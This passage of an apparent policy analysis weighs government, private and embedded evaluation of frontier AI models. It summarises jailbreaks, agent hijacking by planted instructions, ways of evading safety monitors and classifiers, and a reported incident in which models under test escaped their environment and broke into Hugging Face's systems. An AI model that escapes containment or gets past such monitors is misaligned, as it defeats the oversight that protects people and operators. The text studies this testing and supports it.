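Giving testers more time before release wouldn't address every risk. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued afterwards that public release was no longer the important threshold, because a model with harmful goals could do damage during training or internal tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on a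 company's procedures and controls as on the model.

Apollo wants companies to allow embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a company with access comparable to employees'. They usually work in its offices, where they can test its systems, interview its staff, read its records and compare what they learn from each. If the company claims in a document that it monitors every AI agent, an evaluator can question the engineer who runs the monitor and then try to get an agent past it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can also watch models develop during training and follow decisions about how to build and release them.

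Outside testers can follow up on surprises more easily when they work inside the company. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked from OpenAI's offices when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They asked how OpenAI had assembled the data and requested a fuller set of transcripts, and the work took six days instead of the planned two. But Goyal and colleagues note that the three investigators still had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved.

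Charnock et al. recommend that embedded evaluators stay permanently and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Companies change their models and monitoring so often that findings from a single visit soon go out of date, and a company that knows when the next visit is coming can prepare for it. Evaluators who stay for years may become too friendly with the people they are supposed to check, so Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings.

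This kind of access suits questions about how a company behaves, but it can't replace NNSA's classified knowledge.

### Security, staff time and delay

Each additional kind of access creates another way for secrets to leak or for the model to be misused. An outsider can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a careless one could lose the password to it. Companies can reduce these risks with accounts that expire, logs of what testers do, and interfaces that keep the weights on company servers.

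Embedded evaluators can work on company laptops, so the company doesn't have to send sensitive material over the internet. However, they may overhear things unrelated to their work. Two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators could take secrets to competitors (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). One of them said the companies were discussing having their own employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would protect secrets but make it harder for evaluators to compare companies.

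The risk that outside evaluators will take what they learn to a competitor is easy to exaggerate. A company's own engineers know more than any outside evaluator, and many can join a competitor immediately. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an evaluator who has to wait before joining one could pose less of this risk than those engineers.

Access also takes staff time. The AI company has to vet the evaluators, set up their accounts, escort them, answer their questions and check their reports for secrets. Evaluators have to take people off other work, and there aren't many qualified organisations. The analysis can also be expensive. METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to go through the records of the Hugging Face incident.

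Companies racing to release models may care most about delay. Four weeks is a long time to hold back a finished model. If the company keeps improving the model during the evaluation, evaluators may test a different version from the one the public gets. Evaluators can avoid some of the delay by working during training rather than after it. A missed flaw can also cause delay and expense, as when OpenAI had to slow down model development after the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits of embedded assessment to substantially outweigh the downsides. That is plausible for a company that has just had such an incident, but harder to show for one that hasn't.

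### Should governments get more than private evaluators?

The main reasons to trust governments with more access are that they have secure facilities and secrecy laws and don't compete with the companies. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI unusually detailed information about their safeguards, including known weaknesses.

But Anthropic has since given private evaluators very deep access too, so it evidently didn't think that only a government could be trusted with it. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring, in the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI company. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal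 AI Tools* (2026). METR also saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive other unpublished data, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

A government's secure buildings matter less when the evaluator works in the company's own offices. They are still essential for classified tests like NNSA's.

Secrecy laws deter disclosure more than contracts do, but companies have other ways to keep private evaluators quiet. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it, although METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. An evaluator can therefore see a lot of evidence but be unable to publish much of it.

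Commercial rivalry isn't a clear difference between government and private evaluators either. METR, for example, is a nonprofit and doesn't sell a chatbot. Companies worry that evaluators will take what they know to a competitor, but civil servants can change jobs too, and some of UK AISI's staff may well return to the AI companies they came from.

Other industries offer a better argument for giving governments special access. In the United States, at least two government inspectors work permanently at each nuclear power plant, bank examiners are continuously present at the largest banks, and slaughterhouses can't slaughter animals for food without a federal inspector there. The law gives these inspectors a right to be there, but UK AISI and CAISI have no such right at AI companies, so, like METR, they see what the companies agree to show them.

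## Have government testers found flaws that companies missed?

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of weaknesses that government testers had found in their systems. Some were serious, most seem to have been new to the companies, and both companies changed their products because of them. It is much harder to tell whether the companies would soon have found the same flaws themselves.

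### Two bugs in ChatGPT Agent

The clearest case is CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025. The agent can run code and browse the web for a user, including sites where the user has logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in it. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites.

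CAISI first thought the bugs were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. Its team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent reads, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of the user. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

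OpenAI's post clearly says that it was CAISI that first thought the bugs were harmless. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* summarises that post but attributes the mistake to OpenAI's engineers. If CyberScoop were right, OpenAI would have known about the bugs before anyone showed that they mattered, and CAISI would deserve less credit for finding them.

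OpenAI already knew that people could hijack its agent. In one test before release, without the product's other protections, the model resisted only 67% of attempts to make it fetch and leak sensitive information, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI's staff and several cybersecurity organisations had also tried to hijack the agent. CAISI added to this work by examining the ordinary software around the model as well, and recognising that a known weakness in the model made two apparently harmless bugs dangerous.

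This took skill in both conventional hacking and machine learning, which OpenAI could presumably hire. CAISI's team also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the bugs, as others could have. Since the product was already public, someone else might well have found the attack within months. That person might have been a researcher who reported it or a criminal, so finding it early was useful even if OpenAI would have learned of it eventually.

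### OpenAI's biological safeguards

UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would try again. The two teams met about once a week.

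UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Several concerned OpenAI's monitors, AI systems that read conversations and block dangerous ones. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks that got past them, and OpenAI used these to improve the monitors and measure their robustness. Other reports concerned mistakes in how OpenAI had set up the product, which let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. A better monitor would not have fixed these mistakes, because a monitor can't block material that never reaches it. UK AISI found them by testing the product from end to end.

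UK AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. The early rounds used o3, an older OpenAI model, with earlier safeguards, but the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven before releasing ChatGPT Agent.

Other people were attacking the same safeguards. OpenAI recruited 16 experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who sent in 179 submissions. Sixteen of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk, and OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some but not all layers of defence. In total, OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns.

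UK AISI had seven complete attacks and FAR.AI had three partial ones, but differences in time and access could explain most of that gap. UK AISI had been working on the problem since May and could read both the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's internal policy. The 16 biologists had a pre-release version of the ordinary web product.

### The attack that made Anthropic redesign its defences

Anthropic had the US and UK governments test its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The government testers found weaknesses before and after release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

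Some of these flaws had fairly narrow fixes. The testers found that hidden instructions could fool early versions of the classifiers, and Anthropic patched this. They also got harmful requests through by disguising the text, and Anthropic improved its detection. An automated system that the testers had built to improve weaker attacks produced another universal jailbreak, which Anthropic was still using to strengthen its safeguards when it published the post.

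One jailbreak had a much larger effect. It hid harmful exchanges from Anthropic's standard detection methods, and Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. CyberScoop attributes the redesign to the severity of the jailbreak, but Anthropic says it wanted to address the whole class of weakness behind it. This is probably the most valuable finding of the three collaborations, because a company can fix a single jailbreak and still be open to many variations on it. If Anthropic had already understood this kind of weakness, it would presumably have designed its defences differently.

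Anthropic didn't report how many weaknesses there were, when the testers found each one, or which government found it. The table compares the conditions the testers worked under in the three cases.

| Tester and target | Access | Stage of release | Other testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent | Early access to learn how the system worked, then the released product | After release | OpenAI's internal testing and several cybersecurity organisations |
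| UK AISI, OpenAI's biological safeguards | Prototypes, helpful-only models, internal policy and the monitors' reasoning, with some protections and account bans switched off | Before and during the releases of two products | More than 5,000 hours in three campaigns, plus other outside partners |
| CAISI and UK AISI, Anthropic's classifiers | Prototypes, models with anything from no safeguards to all of them, design documents, known vulnerabilities and live classifier scores | Before and after release | Public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws |

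### Would the companies have found the flaws anyway?

A flaw in a prototype is weaker evidence that a company's testing failed than a flaw in a finished product. When UK AISI broke an early version of OpenAI's safeguards in May or June, OpenAI still had weeks of its own testing ahead. Its staff or the hired biologists might have found the same flaw in July if OpenAI hadn't fixed it after UK AISI's report. Finding some of the seven universal attacks may therefore have saved OpenAI time without making the final product safer.

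This objection doesn't apply to the ChatGPT Agent bugs, since OpenAI had finished its pre-release testing and put the product on sale. It is less convincing for the jailbreak that led to Anthropic's redesign. More hours of the same testing might have revealed more jailbreaks, but Anthropic's staff would still have had to notice that the design was at fault.

Anthropic gave the testers a record of vulnerabilities it had already documented so they would not waste time rediscovering them. This made the flaws they reported more likely to be new to the company.

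Neither company attributes any of these findings to classified information. Both praise the governments' national security expertise, but the flaws they describe are software bugs, faulty settings and jailbreaks. In the nuclear case, NNSA had facts that Anthropic could not lawfully obtain, but in these cases the government testers seem to have succeeded through skill, persistence and generous access, which a company can also give its own staff.

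That makes it harder to explain why the companies' staff hadn't found the flaws already. Someone who designs a filter may struggle to imagine how it would fail, and a team preparing for a launch has other work to do. Anthropic values the testers' outside perspective for checking its assumptions. Private testers could also provide that perspective, so these cases support outside testing in general more than government testing in particular.

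### Advantages that real attackers don't have

UK AISI's testers had advantages that OpenAI says real attackers would not have. They could read the reasoning of the monitors they were trying to fool, they knew details of the design, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI also says malicious users would find some of the failures much harder to discover.

The ban system matters most because finding a universal jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts. By the end of the project, UK AISI could still find attacks that beat all of OpenAI's moderation, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many alarms. OpenAI reasons that an ordinary user who set off that many would probably be banned before finishing the attack.

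However, attackers have some advantages that UK AISI lacked. There are many more of them, they can keep trying for as long as the product exists, and they can open new accounts when they lose old ones. OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT Agent includes people who spread their activity over several accounts. A jailbreak is also much easier to copy than to invent, so if one expert publishes a method that works, people with no skill can use it until the company notices.

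Extra access also makes testing faster, because a team that can see why its last attempt failed needs fewer attempts. It can find in a week what might take outsiders months. Since UK AISI has a few weeks and attackers have years, giving UK AISI extra access is a sensible way to find out what attackers might eventually manage. However, we can't infer how long a criminal would need from how long UK AISI takes to find a jailbreak.

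OpenAI's qualification applies much less to CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent. CAISI had learned about the design through early access, but it attacked the product OpenAI had released to the public.

### A jailbreak in every system

These collaborations could be unusual successes that the companies chose to publicise. UK AISI's combined results are a partial check on this, because they cover every system whose safeguards it had tested. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it wrote that it had found universal jailbreaks in every one of these systems. The jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

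Since the success rate was 100%, the effort each jailbreak took is more informative. UK AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new kind of attack.

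The 10-minute result supports the critics who think companies should do more of this work themselves. The jailbreak was already public, so the company could have found the flaw itself by trying published jailbreaks before release. The seven-hour result is better evidence of what a specialist team can add, because the expert had to invent the attack.

The 40-fold difference is easy to over-interpret because it compares just two models, which UK AISI didn't name and which may have come from different companies. It also covers one of the best-defended subjects. UK AISI found jailbreaks much more easily for many other kinds of harmful request, and basic, widely available methods still worked on some recent models. The measure is whether the model complied with a request, not whether a novice could have used the answer.

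More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found that the scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. Government testers are therefore likely to find new flaws most easily at the companies that do the least testing.

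Finding a jailbreak in every system also weakens the claim that companies "missed" them. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and says it aims to make them slow and difficult to find. A company that releases a model on that basis expects to have missed something. The useful discovery is a jailbreak that is faster to find or more damaging than the company thought possible.

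### Six hours with GPT-5.5

The 2026 system cards allow a more direct comparison, because OpenAI reported government results next to its own and those of private testers. In April, it published the card for GPT-5.5, a model with much stronger hacking skills than its predecessors. UK AISI had developed a universal jailbreak for hacking requests in six hours of expert red-teaming. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent.

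OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI couldn't check whether the final version worked, because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI reported that the final safeguards blocked every serious hacking jailbreak it had verified from other outside red-teamers' campaigns. This doesn't establish that they blocked UK AISI's jailbreak or close variations on it.

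Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. UK AISI had also published the jailbreak finding, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported, but nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed the fix.

The capability tests of GPT-5.5 produced fewer surprises. UK AISI found that it solved 90.5% of expert-level hacking tasks when given five attempts at each, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4, though the margins of error overlapped. It completed the simulated 32-step corporate attack in one of ten attempts, which GPT-5.4 had never done. CAISI's experts saw a marginal improvement over another recent OpenAI model. Irregular, a private security lab, found that GPT-5.5 solved seven of its 11 long hacking scenarios, up from five.

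OpenAI also concluded from its own tests that GPT-5.5 had high hacking ability, though in one test the model did not produce a complete working attack on real-world software. UK AISI warned more specifically that the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks from start to finish once it had access. But no tester found evidence that would move the model into a higher risk category. The government testers' clearest contribution for GPT-5.5 was finding the jailbreak.

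### What 700,000 hours of computing missed

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 much harder. Before releasing it in July 2026, the company used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A single A100 chip would need about 80 years to do the same work.

To test the best jailbreak from this search, OpenAI had the model attempt a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the blocking system off, the model solved 83.0% of them under the jailbreak, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without one, so the jailbreak hadn't made it less capable. With the blocking system on, the jailbreak initially succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI added more protections, it succeeded on none.

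Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. They could read the monitor's reasoning and see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. OpenAI reported that it had dealt with all their findings before launch.

UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, apparently without reducing its abilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. OpenAI released the model on 9 July and said it would continue working with the institute.

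This is the best public evidence that a government team can find flaws that a company's large testing programme missed. It is more persuasive than the 2025 cases because OpenAI had clearly made a serious effort and UK AISI succeeded repeatedly. An automated search may be very good at improving the types of attack its designers thought of, but a human expert can try other types.

OpenAI's account is weaker evidence that UK AISI outperformed the private teams. Both had similar access, although OpenAI mentions giving the exact wording of its policies only to UK AISI. The company doesn't report how many jailbreaks the private teams found or how quickly, and they may have found just as many. It also doesn't give the order of events. If UK AISI's early rounds came before OpenAI had added the protections from its own search, some of UK AISI's jailbreaks may have exploited flaws that OpenAI was already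 fixing.

OpenAI also knew that its monitoring system missed some hacking requests. On a deliberately difficult set of test cases, the system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology material but only 80.6% of the high-risk hacking material. UK AISI showed that an expert needed only about an afternoon to develop a reliable way to exploit those gaps.

### When the insiders found more

The result was different for OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, whose system card dates from September 2026. It was the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability on the company's scale. OpenAI's own red-teamers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company added protections against them. Four private organisations also looked for jailbreaks but found none that met OpenAI's criteria of producing prohibited help without making the model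 much less capable.

In this case, the company's staff found flaws that the outsiders didn't. The staff had better access, since they could read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, while the private testers had feedback on which safeguards had blocked them. OpenAI had also made its automated attackers more effective per hour of computing. The model was also harder to break. In a test using known types of jailbreak, without the additional safeguards, it resisted 91.5% of hacking attacks, up from 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous generation.

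OpenAI doesn't mention a government team in its account of this jailbreak testing. UK AISI may not have tested Astra's safeguards, it may have tested them and found nothing, or OpenAI may have left out AISI's findings. Each possibility would imply something different about the value of government testing, and the public can't tell which is true.

### Comparing the lists

The same uncertainty affects the 2025 cases, because the companies decided which ones to describe. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* was a short statement that directed readers to the companies' posts for details. Companies have some reason to credit government testers in these posts, since they want good relations with governments and reporting a flaw they have already fixed makes them look responsible. They have less reason to announce that a government team spent three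 weeks on a model and found nothing. If there were many such tests, the published successes make government testing look more productive than it is.

Companies also have reasons to leave out embarrassing findings, which would bias the record the other way. They sometimes publish unflattering ones, as OpenAI did when it reported that UK AISI expected more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. But outsiders can't tell which omission is more common.

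No published study has given a company team and a government team the same version of a model, the same access and the same number of hours. Such a study would be fairly simple to run. Each team would list every flaw it found, and the company would wait to fix any of them until the teams had compared lists.

The overlap between the lists would also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. Suppose the company finds 20 flaws and the government finds 10, five of which are also on the company's list. The company has found half of the flaws the government found, so it has perhaps found half of all the flaws, which would make about 40 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about 15 would remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking and releasing some, then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

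The real number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws first. The method also works only if the teams search independently, and the companies have good practical reasons not to let them. Companies fix serious flaws as soon as they hear about them, and Anthropic tells government testers which vulnerabilities it already knows about so that the testers can look for others.

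## How much government testing repeats what companies do or should do?

Anthropic's list of known flaws helps government testers avoid some repetition, but critics think much of the testers' work is wasted, either because companies have already run the same tests or because they should run them themselves. A company that has already run a test hasn't left it to the government, so the two complaints rarely apply to the same test.

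Comparing published methods is a fair way to check the complaint that government testing repeats what companies already do. The complaint that it does what companies should do themselves is mostly about what they owe the public, though evidence can help show whether free government testing makes them test less.

### The same kinds of test

OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI test for the same dangers in much the same ways. The table compares some of their tests. Its details come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and from *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to break into step by step.

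| Method | OpenAI and Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | OpenAI uses the hardest tier of a public set; Anthropic uses flaws in Chrome, Firefox and other real software | Its own challenges, at four levels of difficulty |
| Cyber ranges | OpenAI has 15 of its own, and both companies use scenarios from the security lab Irregular | Its own ranges, including a company network and an industrial control system |
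| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic uses virology questions, long design tasks and panels of experts | Tests in both fields, and attempts to get weapons advice past safeguards |
| Jailbreak searches | AI models that attack other models, plus staff and hired red teams | Human experts and automated attacks, often with a view of how the safeguards work |

The critics are right that governments and companies use similar testing methods, but most of the individual tasks are different. It is a bit like two teachers setting their own exams on the same syllabus. A student who does well on the first exam will probably do well on the second, but taking both makes a lucky result less likely.

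Companies repeat one another's tests more exactly than UK AISI repeats them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have reported results on a test by Irregular, a private firm, in which a model must carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the companies' figures are comparable. Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark never did. A private firm can therefore provide a common test for rival companies, which weakens one argument for having a government do it.

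The results for GPT-6 Astra overlapped too. OpenAI put the model in its highest category of hacking ability in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that Astra solved the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run. People who believed OpenAI in September already knew that Astra was exceptionally good at hacking.

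UK AISI's test did show more clearly how much had changed. A model that scores 94% leaves its successor little room to improve, but GPT-5.6 Sol had failed Zero Energy every time. Zero Energy also had stronger security than UK AISI's earlier company network, and its builders hadn't deliberately left a way in. Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true, since Zero Energy may be easier than Irregular's toughest targets. Someone who read only one of them would understand Astra's limits less well.

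### Why similar tests give different answers

Two teams can run almost the same test and report very different scores because they count successes differently. OpenAI counts one of its cyber ranges as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, while Epoch AI lists UK AISI's hacking scores as averages over single attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of passing by the first method, but scores 10% by the second.

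UK AISI's figures for GPT-5.5 vary in the same way. Digital Watch reported that the model scored 90.5% on expert-level hacking challenges when allowed five attempts at each, and that its average pass rate was 71.4%. The higher figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one if the first failed attempt would set off an alarm. A government could account for this difference without rerunning the test by asking the company how many attempts the model made and how many succeeded.

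A second round of testing can be worthwhile when the model has changed since the first. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, some people argued that it was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that part of the confusion came from earlier tests of a version that nobody outside Anthropic was going to use. The version Anthropic gave to its partners did better when UK AISI and others tested it. Epoch AI estimated that this version was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

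Graders can also make mistakes. ExploitGym is a public test in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An AI judge then checks that the attack used the right flaw. In Anthropic's tests, the judge was the same model that had carried out the attack. Expert reviews of sample transcripts supported this method of judging, but a model that misunderstands a flaw when attacking may misunderstand it again when judging. An outside team with a different judge would be more likely to notice the mistake.

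Human experts also disagree, so repeating an assessment by a small panel can be useful. Anthropic asked three chemistry experts to rate how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a chemical weapon, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The median was 3, but it would have fallen to 1.5 if a government chemist had joined the panel and also given it a 0.

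A company can also make its model look safer or more capable by choosing which tests to run, or by training the model on the questions. *Under the radar?* (2024), a study of AI evaluation by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, suggested that governments keep some of their tests confidential for this reason. When METR tested Mythos 5.1, the model did particularly well at a timed AI-training task, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained it for tasks like that one. The model performed below expert level on METR's more open-ended research tasks.

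A confidential government test can therefore be worth running even if the company has tested the same ability. But the government has to keep writing new questions. UK AISI has been making its hacking tests harder since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the models keep catching up.

### Should the companies be doing this work?

Even if repeating a test is useful, critics think the company should do the testing and pay for it, rather than taxpayers, because the company creates the risk, collects the revenue and knows the model best. They also worry that free government testing makes companies test less and takes up the time of scarce experts.

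Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, complain that evaluators spend public and charitable money helping AI companies and get nothing binding in return. Anton Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that companies can benefit from alarming results, because a test showing that a model is dangerously good at hacking also shows how capable it is. If so, the public may be paying for some of the companies' publicity as well as their safety work.

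Leicht would prefer evaluation firms to be ordinary businesses, hired and directed by governments and others with no stake in the evaluation industry. This could free government scientists from routine tests, but it wouldn't save taxpayers money unless AI companies paid for the tests.

Even if companies should pay for testing, the government can still run the tests. American drug makers pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. AI companies could pay similar fees to a government evaluator, which would address the complaint that government testing subsidises them.

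The subsidy for an individual jailbreak may also be small. An expert at the top of UK AISI's pay scale for staff below its senior leaders earns about £85 an hour, so the six hours spent breaking GPT-5.5's safeguards cost around £500 in pay. The same hours from someone earning £2 million a year at an AI company would have cost about £7,000. Preparation, computing and unsuccessful work elsewhere would add a lot to either figure. Still, OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would have cost $700,000 at only a dollar per hour of computing. A company with that budget can afford the wages, so it must rely on the government for other reasons.

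### Does free testing make companies test less?

Anthropic left the chemical weapons testing of Claude Opus 4 to governments, which is some evidence that free government testing leads companies to do less of their own. By September 2026, however, Anthropic had chemical defence specialists on its own panel for Mythos 5.1. It was evidently able to do at least part of this work, and did so even though free government testing existed.

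OpenAI's jailbreak testing is evidence against the worry that companies test less when governments test for them. The company put far more effort into finding jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 than in earlier models, while UK AISI was still testing its safeguards for free. It may have done so partly because outsiders kept breaking those safeguards. Neither case is conclusive, because models became much more dangerous over the same period and the companies would probably have tested them more anyway. A more informative study would compare what companies spent on testing before and after they began working with governments, and check whether they spent less on the risks that governments covered.

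Losing experts' time is a more serious problem than paying their wages. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber test. UK AISI expected it to remain unsolved for some time, but the models solved it on the first attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

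Critics can reasonably object to Zero Energy, since OpenAI could have built another cyber range or paid Irregular for one. But UK AISI designed the range with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, whose experience of real attacks may have made it more realistic. UK AISI also expects to use its tests on models from other companies, which would spread the cost. However, it won't learn much about how the models differ if they all solve the range every time.

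The argument about scarce experts is weaker when the experts aren't interchangeable. Few people can both trick chatbots and judge a bomb design, so if UK AISI stopped looking for jailbreaks, NNSA wouldn't gain any weapons scientists. The two kinds of work do compete for money, managers' attention, secure computing and the few people who can do both.

Some people think the argument misunderstands the role of government. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a newsletter essay from early 2025, argued that measuring risks such as biological attacks and large cyberattacks was "obviously a government function", and that there would be little point in having a government that didn't do it. This is a good reason for governments to understand the risks, but a weaker reason for them to run every test themselves, because they could sometimes understand the risks by reading a company's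 results and asking difficult questions.

The essay also proposed that the American institute publish free tools and guidelines for building evaluations, partly to help buyers such as hospitals, which struggle to find out whether an AI system is reliable enough for their work. This would be a better use of public money than many repeated tests, because a company has little reason to build testing tools for its rivals, while a government can build them once for everyone.

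### Who has to prove what?

The campaigners also have a more basic objection, which would apply even if the companies paid for everything. Leading AI researchers have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely this is. The campaigners therefore think a company should have to prove that its research is safe before continuing. Evaluators let the company continue until somebody proves that a particular model is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. UK AISI doesn't claim to certify models as safe, so a company can release a government-tested model that nobody has shown to be safe.

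Leicht supports evaluations but worries that if alarming results come out with each new model and the company releases it anyway, people will get used to ignoring them. He thinks evaluators should demand that companies stop if the results mean that models are seriously dangerous now. If the results mainly show where the technology is heading, he thinks dramatic reports will make later warnings less believable. He wants evaluations to lead to clear recommendations, ranging from no release to unrestricted release.

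Other people concerned about AI risk disagreed with the campaigners. Some pointed out that the EU, South Korea, California and New York had already passed AI laws, and that evaluators' work had helped bring about some of them. Others thought lawmakers would struggle to require tests that nobody knew how to run. If evaluators develop the methods first, a legislature only has to make them compulsory. In a country with no AI law, somebody has to persuade the legislature to pass one, so the burden of proof is already on the public, and test results can help meet it.

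One defender of evaluations compared AI with medicines. American companies could once sell almost any drug. In 1938 Congress required them to show that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 that they worked. The defender argued that earlier regulation had prepared the way for these stricter rules. But both laws also followed public outrage over drugs that had killed or injured people, so the campaigners could reasonably reply that years of careful testing may not shift the burden of proof without a disaster.

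One commenter on the campaigners' side suggested that it might be kinder for evaluators to share mainly the information that prompts people to act, because a minister who hears that a model can't yet cause some catastrophe may relax and later regret not having acted sooner. He admitted that his suggestion was not a solid basis for decisions. It would be a terrible policy for a government evaluator, because ministers would soon learn that its silence meant good news and would discount its warnings.

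The defenders have the stronger argument on whether testing prevents regulation, because good tests make regulation easier to write. But the campaigners are right that failing to find a danger in a few weeks of testing doesn't prove that a model is safe, and a law that only made today's tests compulsory wouldn't change that. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded in 2024 that regulators would need the power both to test models and to block unsafe ones.

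Putting the burden of proof on companies could also reduce duplication. The FDA examines a drug maker's clinical trial data and inspects some of the trial sites, but it doesn't generally repeat the trials. A government could take a similar approach to AI by reading a company's test transcripts and repeating only a random sample of the tests.

A government can spot-check a company's test results by repeating a small random sample of them. Suppose a company reports 1,000 results and 5% of them are wrong. If the government repeats 60 and can recognise a wrong result, it has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one. It would need a larger sample to catch rarer mistakes, and it would learn nothing about a dangerous ability that the company hadn't thought to test. Spot checks are therefore useful for hacking challenges and biology questions, which have a fixed list of tasks, but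 much less useful for red-teaming, which is meant to find problems that aren't on the list.

### What two teams learn from finding the same flaws

The overlap between two red teams' lists of flaws is useful in itself, even though it can look like wasted effort. Suppose a company finds 40 flaws and a government team, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are also on the company's list. Two-thirds of the government team's findings are then repeats.

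But the fish-counting method, which ecologists call capture–recapture, uses those ten to estimate the total number of flaws:

40 × 15 / 10 = 60

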